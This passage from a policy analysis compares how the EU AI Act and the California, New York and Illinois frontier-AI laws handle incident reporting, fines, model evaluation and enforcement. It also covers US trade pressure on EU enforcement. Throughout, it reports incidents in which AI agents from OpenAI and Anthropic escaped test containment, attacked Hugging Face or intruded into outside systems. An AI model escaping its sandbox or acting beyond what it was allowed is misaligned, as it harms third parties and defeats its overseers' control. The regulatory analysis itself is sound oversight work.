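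If the company made a serious assessment after July, its confidential summaries of internal risk would presumably mention the escape too. Arnold and Llerena warn that without a required minimum standard for such assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones.

It is also unclear whether running a model through a benchmark counts as "internal use". The provision's purpose suggests that it should, because a model being evaluated with its safeguards off is at least as dangerous as one that helps staff write code. A court could still decide that testing a model is different from using it.

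### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 was in force in July 2026. Both define a critical safety incident as California does, so an identical attack next year would raise the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk. If New York's 72-hour reporting deadline had applied and the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had from 20 July to 23 July to report it.

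New York could narrow the gap without a new statute by using its rule-making power to require developers to report escapes from a test environment even when nobody is hurt.

The table sets out the position under each law. "Settled" means that the text leaves no serious room for argument.

| Incident and law | Was it covered? | Was it reportable? | To whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, AI Act | Disputed; stronger case for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model | Disputed | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 25 July under the Code |
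| Anthropic intrusions, AI Act | Disputed; depends partly on release dates | Disputed | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days from awareness under the Code, if a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Hugging Face attack, SB 53 | Settled: the law reaches unreleased frontier models | Disputed; probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, if reportable |
| Anthropic intrusions, SB 53 | Settled: the law reaches unreleased frontier models | Disputed; very probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, if reportable |
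| Either incident, RAISE Act | Settled: no, not yet in force | Settled: no | No one | No deadline |
| Either incident, Illinois's SB 315 | Settled: no, not yet in force | Settled: no | No one | No deadline |

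## What a violation can cost

If a developer with OpenAI's 2025 revenue hid an incident that both the AI Act and California's SB 53 require it to report, the European Commission could fine it close to $400 million, while California could collect at most $1 million.

### Fines under the AI Act

The Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, it must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

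- infringed the Act's rules, for example the duty to reduce systemic risks
- ignored a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested
- refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate

The maximum fine for model developers is the same for every violation, so a company that misleads the AI Office about its copyright policy risks as much as one that releases a dangerous model without testing it. Companies that make AI systems rather than models face a lower maximum for giving authorities false information, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

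A provider that took reasonable care has a defence even if it broke a rule, because the Commission has to show at least negligence.

The €15 million figure is a maximum fine, not a minimum, and it applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is higher. A provider with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. For a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the maximum is close to a third of a year's revenue.

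### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also demand changes to a model or to its sale. It can ask a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

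Article 93 attaches no such condition to the harshest demand, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This may be a drafting accident, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably still expect strong reasons, because EU measures must be proportionate. But the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, lists all three among the general ways to enforce providers' obligations, so the Commission could try to use them against a company that persistently refused to document a safe model.

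Withdrawing a chatbot or an API would mean blocking European customers. Withdrawal would achieve much less for a model that anyone can download, since the developer could take down its own copy but not retrieve those already downloaded.

Before making a demand, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers, for example, to limit a model's hacking abilities to vetted customers, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Article 101 doesn't list breaking such a promise as a separate ground for a fine, so to impose one the Commission would probably have to treat the breach as an infringement of the Act.

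The penalty clauses of the three state laws provide only for money.

### What the states can collect

In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) applies this penalty to a developer that makes a prohibited false statement or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own safety framework.

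The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* covers the same conduct and caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same caps and adds a penalty for failing to have the annual audit. If a company with no earlier violations skipped its first two audits, it would owe at most $4 million for doing so.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
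|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can private persons sue over a violation? | Not for the penalty | The act gives them no right to | The act gives them no right to |

Employees are a partial exception, because those who suffer retaliation for a protected report can sue. Private parties can still sue under other laws. The Illinois act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, and New York's act lets a developer argue in its defence that someone else caused the harm.

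All three penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the clauses set no penalty if it fails to. An attorney general might still be able to act under another law, such as consumer protection law. The EU's fines, with their €15 million maximum, do apply to companies of this size.

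The state penalties also cover missing paperwork, dishonesty and broken commitments, but not harm. A company that followed its framework and reported honestly and on time would owe nothing under these clauses, even if its model had contributed to a disaster.

Illinois has a separate penalty for failing to register. A developer that operates a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement risks $1,000 a day, after a notice and a hearing, on top of any fees it owes. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives the same daily figure for New York. At that rate, a full year without registering would cost $365,000. The Illinois attorney general could perhaps add up to $1 million by arguing that the statement is a document the company had to send to the state.

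### The maximum for four American developers

The EU's 3% applies to the revenue a company has booked over a financial year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, citing the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not published its accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts its revenue at $13.07 billion, based on leaked documents that the Financial Times verified and OpenAI declined to comment on. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported roughly $400 billion in revenue for 2025, and Meta reported roughly $200 billion.

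OpenAI's maximum EU fine is 3% of $13.07 billion, or $392 million, which equals the maximum penalties for 392 violations of SB 53. New York and Illinois limit the penalty to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it would take 132 violations in either state to reach the EU maximum.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | EU maximum | Maximum SB 53 violations to match it | Maximum New York or Illinois violations to match it |
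|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.585 billion | $138 million | 138 | 47 |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion (press report) | $392 million | 392 | 132 |
| Meta | About $200 billion | About $6 billion | About 6,000 | About 2,000 |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion | About $12 billion | About 12,000 | About 4,000 |

The last two rows assume that the Commission counts the whole group's revenue, including advertising. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* reads it as group turnover. If a court counted only the turnover of the subsidiary that provides the model, the maximum fine could be much lower.

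Journalists often quote a run rate, which projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year, but it is a poor basis for calculating the maximum fine. Investors put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion before a correction brought it down to about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The error, which came from applying Anthropic's calculation method to OpenAI, would have overstated the maximum fine by $600 million.

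Which year's revenue the Commission uses matters a great deal for companies growing this quickly. Article 101 doesn't define the "preceding" financial year, but in EU competition law it is the one before the Commission's decision. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to begin in late 2026 or January 2027, so any fine would probably depend on revenue from 2026 or later.

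Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. If its fourth quarter equals its third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and its EU maximum about $1.5 billion, eleven times the figure in the table. The maximum under SB 53 will still be $1 million. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter. Its revenue in those two quarters exceeded its revenue for all of 2025.

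### What determines the actual amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. It doesn't list aggravating or mitigating factors such as past offences, profit from the breach or cooperation with investigators, although the Commission could probably consider them as part of gravity.

The Commission must also take into account commitments that a company made under the Code or during a structured dialogue. This should reduce the fine for a company that kept them. If a signatory broke a commitment, the Commission could argue that the company knew what was expected, which would make negligence easier to prove.

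A provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. It can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The state laws tie the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation but contain no rule for counting violations. If a company reports an incident 30 days late, it has probably committed one violation, though an attorney general could try to count each day. If it promised to run a cyber evaluation before every release and skipped four, the better count is four. If it published a false claim about compliance on its website and repeated it in two interviews, that might count as one false statement or three.

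Neither New York nor Illinois defines a "subsequent" violation, which leaves the maximum penalty unclear when an attorney general proves several violations in a single lawsuit. For ten violations, the maximum in each state is $28 million if every violation after the first counts as subsequent, or $10 million if the higher limit applies only after a court has already penalised the company once. California's maximum for the same ten violations is $10 million, so even on the harsher reading the three states together could collect at most $66 million.

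### Losing European customers

A fine is paid once, but a restriction on a model lasts until the company satisfies the Commission. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year of enforcement. He argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* that having to stop using a system until someone can prove it compliant might hurt more than a fine.

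Whether he is right depends on how much a company earns from the model in Europe. Suppose a developer makes 20% of its revenue in the EU and all of it depends on one model. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide revenue, equals 15% of a year's European sales, or about 55 days of sales. If the model were off the EU market for longer than that, the company would lose more in sales than from the fine. If Europe supplied only 10% of its revenue, the two losses would be equal after about 110 days.

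The estimate leaves out the computing costs the company would save by not serving those customers. It also leaves out customers who switch to a competitor and don't return, and losing them would probably cost more over time.

A fine may cost Alphabet and Meta more than withdrawing an AI model from Europe would. Most of their revenue comes from advertising, which would largely continue after a withdrawal, but the fine would depend on their total revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on selling access to their models, so a withdrawal would threaten most of their European business.

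### Whether the state penalties can deter

The main objection to the state penalties is that they are too small. At its third-quarter rate of nearly $17 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. When Illinois enacted its law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026).

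A company's incentive to comply also depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose another month of safety testing would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and the authorities would discover a skipped test half the time. In California, the expected fine for skipping the test would be at most $500,000. Under the EU maximum, the expected fine would be $69 million for a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, still less than the cost of testing. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be $750 million, and testing would cost less than the expected fine even if the Commission imposed only a fifth of the maximum.

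Lawmakers had considered higher penalties. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature had passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which the deal with Governor Hochul cut to $1 million and $3 million. She reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Even the earlier figures would have been small for these companies, since it would take 39 penalties of $10 million to match OpenAI's EU maximum.

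Defenders of the state laws can reply that the penalty is only part of what a company risks. A lawsuit by an attorney general would expose the company's conduct to customers, journalists and courts, and large customers may be hard to replace. Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Losing one of them would cost the company, on average, more than $1.6 billion over a similar period.

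The evidence from 2026 that incidents drive customers away is weak. After their July disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported revenue growth of nearly 50% for the quarter. They might have grown faster without the incidents, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

Lawsuits can cost far more than state penalties. Anthropic's 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion for settling Bartz, a copyright case that authors brought over the company's use of pirated books. That is 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53 and almost eleven times the EU maximum on the same year's revenue. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company warns investors of liabilities its insurance may not cover, but a prospectus lists almost every conceivable risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how the company behaves.

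The Bartz case is also a poor guide to liability for safety failures, because copyright law lets authors claim damages within a set range for each work without proving a loss. Someone who sues over an unsafe model generally has to show an injury and link it to the company's conduct. A skipped evaluation usually injures nobody, so liability becomes relevant only after the harm that the state laws are meant to prevent. Victims could then cite the company's published framework, because a broken promise is evidence of carelessness.

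False-statement claims don't require an injury to the public. SB 53 lets the attorney general act on a misleading statement about safety, and investors can sue under securities law if a company sells shares with a misleading prospectus. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus discloses that its models intruded into outside systems. False-statement claims work best against specific promises, so companies have another reason to write vague ones.

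The amendments that cut California's maximum penalty also weakened these substitutes. According to the Assembly analysis, they made the summaries of internal risk confidential, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The public therefore learns less about a company's mistakes, and the attorney general has fewer grounds to sue.

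Publicity and liability probably deter large developers more than the state penalties do, but mostly from violations that outsiders can see. A company that quietly skips a test risks only a small fine and is unlikely to be caught. A maximum based on revenue would make the fine large enough to matter. Even 1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be $46 million per violation, though the state would still depend on employees, and in Illinois on auditors, to discover violations.

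## Who enforces the rules and what they have done

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to dozens of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but had not opened proceedings against either. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in 2026, and California officials do most of their enforcement work out of public view.

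### The AI Office

Officials in the AI Office prepare the cases, and the Commission imposes any fine. In spring 2026 the office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said about ten companies have the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That would be about four safety staff per company, if they did nothing else.

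The AI Office has plenty of other work. The European Commission explained when enforcement began that the office also supervises AI systems that run on their own provider's model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November briefing the office gave to the Advisory Forum, which includes representatives of industry and civil society. The briefing covered enforcement, innovation projects, a cybersecurity plan and the automation of AI research.

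When the office inspects a system such as ChatGPT, it can interview people and visit the provider's premises, according to Mondaq. For the underlying model, it relies on requests for information and its own tests. The right to visit premises is probably most useful against a European subsidiary, since Commission officials would presumably need American consent to inspect an office in San Francisco.

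Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on what companies chose to offer. Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, but the Commission could not have required that access or chosen what kind it got. Virkkunen told Agence Europe that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

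### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission also has 60 outside advisers, the members of its Scientific Panel, whom it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, warn the AI Office about systemic risks, and advise it on classifying and testing models. According to the Commission, most work at universities, and the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector.

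Before the Commission chose the scientific panel's members, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, worried in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would keep out the best candidates. He reported that member states had secured at least one seat each and reserved 80% of the seats, or 48, for experts from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced models. He wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies that make them.

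The final list meets the quotas, with 50 members from the favoured countries and at least one from every EU state. It also includes the kind of person Zenner asked for. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in them. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The quotas therefore seem to have excluded less expertise than Zenner feared, but the members all have other jobs, and the list doesn't show how much time they can spare.

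The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. It also discussed how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help build their successors. At its next regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still settling the scope of their first work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then they had contributed questions to an ongoing inquiry.

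### How the Commission gets access to a model

The Commission normally begins by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a GPAI provider to supply whatever is necessary to show compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works and what must happen before a fine. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

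Suppose a developer reports that its model completed four of ten simulated cyberattacks, one short of the developer's own danger threshold, and the AI Office suspects that the testers didn't try hard enough. The Commission adopts a decision that states what kind of access to the model it wants, under what conditions and by when. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as a connection fast enough for thousands of test runs.

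The access can match that of the company's own employees. It may include the source code, the servers that run the model and the weights (the model's parameters), and it may let testers inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. To repeat the ten attacks, officials might need only an API with the safety filters switched off. To find out whether criminals could make the model more dangerous with further training, they would probably need the weights or a way to train the model on the company's servers.

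The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the company could see which questions officials asked and train the model to answer them well.

A company's strongest argument against a demand for the weights is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. The company could offer access on its own servers instead, and the Commission would have to explain why that was not enough. But the company may not impose restrictions that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

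### Who runs the tests

The AI Office can hire independent experts for an evaluation. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose from a standing list that it compiles through an open call, or use the EU's ordinary contracting procedures. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain security protocols. The provider can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skill.

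The independence test is hard to apply in such a small field. The Commission must consider whether an evaluator shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts it has had with that provider or another over at least the previous 12 months. Many organisations that know how to test frontier models learned by working for the developers. Irregular, for example, was one of Anthropic's testing partners.

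The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not ban them outright. The Commission can therefore hire an experienced evaluator that has worked for a competitor of the company under investigation, though the company could cite such contracts to object to almost any evaluator with relevant experience.

### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission can send requests, test a model and demand corrective measures without opening formal proceedings. Opening them starts the process that can end in a fine. The main steps are these:

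| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The company supplies documents and answers | Set in each request |
| Model evaluation | Officials or outside experts test the model | Access deadline set in the decision |
| Interim measures | In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before it opens proceedings | None stated |
| Opening | The Commission starts proceedings that can lead to a fine | None |
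| Preliminary findings | The Commission tells the company what it appears to have done wrong | None |
| Reply | The company responds in up to 50 pages, plus evidence | At least 21 days |
| Decision | The Commission fines the company or closes the case | Five years from the conduct, with extensions |

Interim measures are the Commission's fastest way to stop a model. It needs evidence that, at first sight, shows an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It could act, for example, if a company was about to launch a model in Europe that helped users make a pathogen, without ever having assessed that risk. The company might answer that it had infringed nothing yet, because most of its duties begin when the model reaches the market. But the regulation expressly allows the Commission to prevent a model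 from being made available, which suggests that the Commission expects to act before or soon after a launch.

A company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings cite, with confidential passages removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but may not show it to the company. This protects third parties, since a file on OpenAI might contain secrets from Hugging Face or a competitor that OpenAI's engineers should not learn. The company doesn't get the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the Scientific Panel.

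The 21 days are a minimum, and the Commission can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons before it expires. Evidence in annexes does not count towards the 50 pages. A company disputing whether a test drew out a model's full ability could easily need the extra time and the annexes.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the case. It can reopen the case if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information, the risks from the model change significantly, or the company breaks a promise that the Commission had made binding. The power to reopen gives these promises more force, since breaking one is not a separate ground for a fine.

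The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time when the Court of Justice is reviewing the decision. If a company skipped a required evaluation on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until about 1 March 2032. A request sent on 1 March 2030 would extend that to 2035, and a further request in 2034 could extend it only to 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

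### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August, less than a month after they took effect. One group of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered their security, their use of outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

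She described the questions in two speeches in October. On 9 October, in opening remarks to the Scientific Panel, she said the first requests had gone to leading providers around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she confirmed that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules but named no company.

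Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the AI Act requires the makers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside experts, while the Code requires them, with exceptions. A company that signed the Code would find it hard to dispute her claim, but one that refused, such as Meta, could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies the Act. The Commission sent the companies guidance on external evaluation with its questions. The guidance shows what officials expect but cannot add a duty to the Act.

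A second group of requests concerned training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, they went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen put the number at about 20 for this group and about ten for the safety group, so Mondaq's figure may count both.

These cases are much easier to investigate than the safety cases because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. Some recipients may still have a defense, since providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because one that had published no summary but was talking informally to the AI Office apparently didn't receive a formal demand.

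### The questions about escaped agents

The AI Office also wanted to know about the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews.

Accounts differ on when the Commission questioned the companies. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks, and Bloomberg's sources also give October. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the specific questions about incidents had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. The later date seems right for those questions, because the panel helped write them and did not hold its special meeting on the incidents until 9 October. The August requests may explain the earlier reports, though the Commission could also have written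 to the companies in October.

The Commission asked the companies about every time models had breached containment, whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The first question covers incidents that a company has never made public. It may be hard to answer accurately, since companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to Virkkunen. A provider that negligently gives an incomplete answer risks a fine, so it has a reason to search its records before replying, as Anthropic did with its evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

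The third question may be the most useful to the Commission because it also concerns the models that both companies already sell in Europe. It would therefore be relevant even if the Act does not cover unreleased models.

Hardwareluxx noted in October that nobody had made public whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. The form matters more for AI systems, because a company may ignore a simple request but must be accurate if it replies. For GPAI models, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request.

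KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent two requests each to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies replied on 24 November. If the second request went out on 6 November, they replied 18 days later. Either company could have refused, arguing that tests of an unreleased model lie outside the Commission's powers, and a court might then have had to settle the point.

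On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission would still have to send preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days before it could fine them.

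In her speech to the panel, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But the only companies the Commission has said it sent incident questions to are OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that published detailed accounts. If companies conclude that openness brings an investigation, they will disclose less. The Commission could reduce this risk by questioning the others too and by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

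### The state authorities

California made two existing bodies responsible for SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general. The emergency office mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, but it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, which could help it understand a report about stolen model parameters or an escaped AI agent. SB 53 doesn't require either body to hire people who can test a model.

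The attorney general's lawyers can subpoena documents and question witnesses, as they do in consumer protection cases. In the example of the model that completed four of ten attacks, they could obtain the test records and ask the testers whether a manager told them to stop early. To show that a better test would have produced a higher score, they would need outside experts and probably a court order for access to the model. They might not get the chance to show this, because SB 53 has no separate rule about weak tests.

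New York's office will probably be better placed. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has years of experience with a 72-hour deadline for banks and insurers to report cyber incidents, the same period the RAISE Act uses. Because large frontier developers will pay its costs, the office could expand without other taxpayers' money. But it has no enforcement record yet. Supervising a bank's security also differs from judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so the office will need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

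Illinois will leave most of its checking to the private auditors whom developers must hire from 2028.

### What the states have done

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI in 2026 of violating SB 53. Such a complaint can draw officials' attention to a broken promise, but the attorney general doesn't have to act on it or announce whether he is investigating.

In the EU, a company that builds a GPAI model into its own product can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. For example, a hospital software firm could complain that it never received the documentation it needs. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company before closing them. Advocacy groups like the Midas Project cannot use this procedure.

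Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating. In ECO's account, she did not name the states or the laws they were using, and an attorney general could be relying on consumer protection or computer crime law. Neither her remark nor the Midas Project's complaint is an enforcement action under SB 53.

SB 53's confidentiality rules make it hard to track California's work under the law, at least until the emergency office publishes its first annual report in 2027. But a penalty requires a lawsuit, which would normally become public when the attorney general filed it.

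### How the two sides compare

| | European Commission | State authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 40 safety staff in spring 2026, 60 advisers and hired evaluators | Lawyers and emergency agencies; a dedicated office in New York from 2027 |
| Access to models | Can demand it, including the weights | No right in the three acts to test a model; can subpoena records |
| Speed | No deadline for a decision, but can block a model in an emergency | Early reports of some incidents; penalties require a lawsuit |
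| Independence | Part of the EU's political executive | Elected attorneys general; New York's office is under the governor |

The Commission's biggest advantage over the states is its access to models. Both can discover that a company lied about a test, but the Commission can also repeat the test and find that an honest company got the wrong answer. By early December it had not publicly used this power, and one demanding evaluation could occupy a large part of a team of 40.

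Neither the EU nor the US states are clearly faster at enforcement. The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers, but it did not ask about the incidents until 108 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission took almost two years from opening proceedings against X to imposing a fine in December 2025. A frontier developer can release several new models in that time. A state attorney general can sue without preliminary findings, but the company can then contest the case in court for years, and the frontier laws provide no power to stop a release in the meantime.

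Cyber incidents can develop much faster than either procedure. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* warns that advanced AI can produce a working attack on a software flaw within minutes or hours. Early reports therefore matter a great deal, which supports deadlines as short as New York's.

Neither side is free of political influence. Virkkunen, the commissioner who oversees the AI Office, is also responsible for promoting European AI. She told TVN24 that the most important task was to speed up Europe's own models so that Europe doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones. An American company under investigation could cite that remark as evidence of bias. The procedure offers some protection, since the company can answer the findings and appeal to the Court of Justice. The August requests also went to Chinese firms.

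State attorneys general are elected separately from governors, so a governor who wants to protect local AI companies can't simply order the attorney general to drop a case. New York's new office is less independent of the governor, who appoints the head of its parent department. California also has a financial reason to be cautious, since several of the largest developers pay taxes and employ thousands of people there.

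The Commission decides as a body, so a case against an American company could also stall for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Uuk reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, which suggests the groups were not sure it would happen.

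## Pressure from Washington on EU enforcement

The Commission can legally fine American AI developers, but a retaliatory tariff could cost Europe far more than the fine would raise. President Trump has treated EU penalties on American technology companies as a trade dispute since early 2025.

### American objections to the AI Act

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum on what he called overseas extortion of American companies. He directed his administration to consider tariffs in response to foreign governments' digital taxes, "fines, practices, and policies", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025). A fine under the AI Act would fit that description.

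The same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that European rules should not "strangle" the AI industry. At about the same time, the Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made companies pay for harm caused by their AI systems. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that Virkkunen denied American pressure was the reason and said the aim was to encourage innovation and investment.

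In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The letter isn't public, but a person who knew its contents said the Mission had asked the EU to pause the whole phased introduction of the AI Act until it dealt with American concerns, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

The Commission refused to back down (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*). The final Code appeared in July 2025, ten weeks after the Commission had planned to publish a fourth draft, and the duties for GPAI models began on schedule in August. The letter doesn't seem to have weakened the text much. Members of the European Parliament had complained that the March draft made too many risks optional, and the final version partly addressed their complaint.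 Brando Benifei, a former negotiator of the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy Trump, because "it would never be enough".

### The trade deal and what followed

Euronews (2025) reported that American officials also criticised the AI Act by name during the 2025 trade negotiations, along with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The two sides reached a deal in July and set out its terms on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The deal capped US tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

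Washington and Brussels disagree about what their trade deal means for digital rules. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in December 2025 that the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Read narrowly, that language still lets the EU fine an American company under a rule that applies equally to everyone. But most companies with the most advanced models are American, so even an impartial regulator would fine mainly American firms, and Washington could call the result discriminatory.

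Within a week of the joint statement, Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with "substantial additional tariffs" and limits on exports of advanced technology such as chips, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. Later that year his officials made clear that they would not lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its technology rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, answered in an interview that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). His refusal matters because a trade commissioner has more reason than most of his colleagues to want a compromise.

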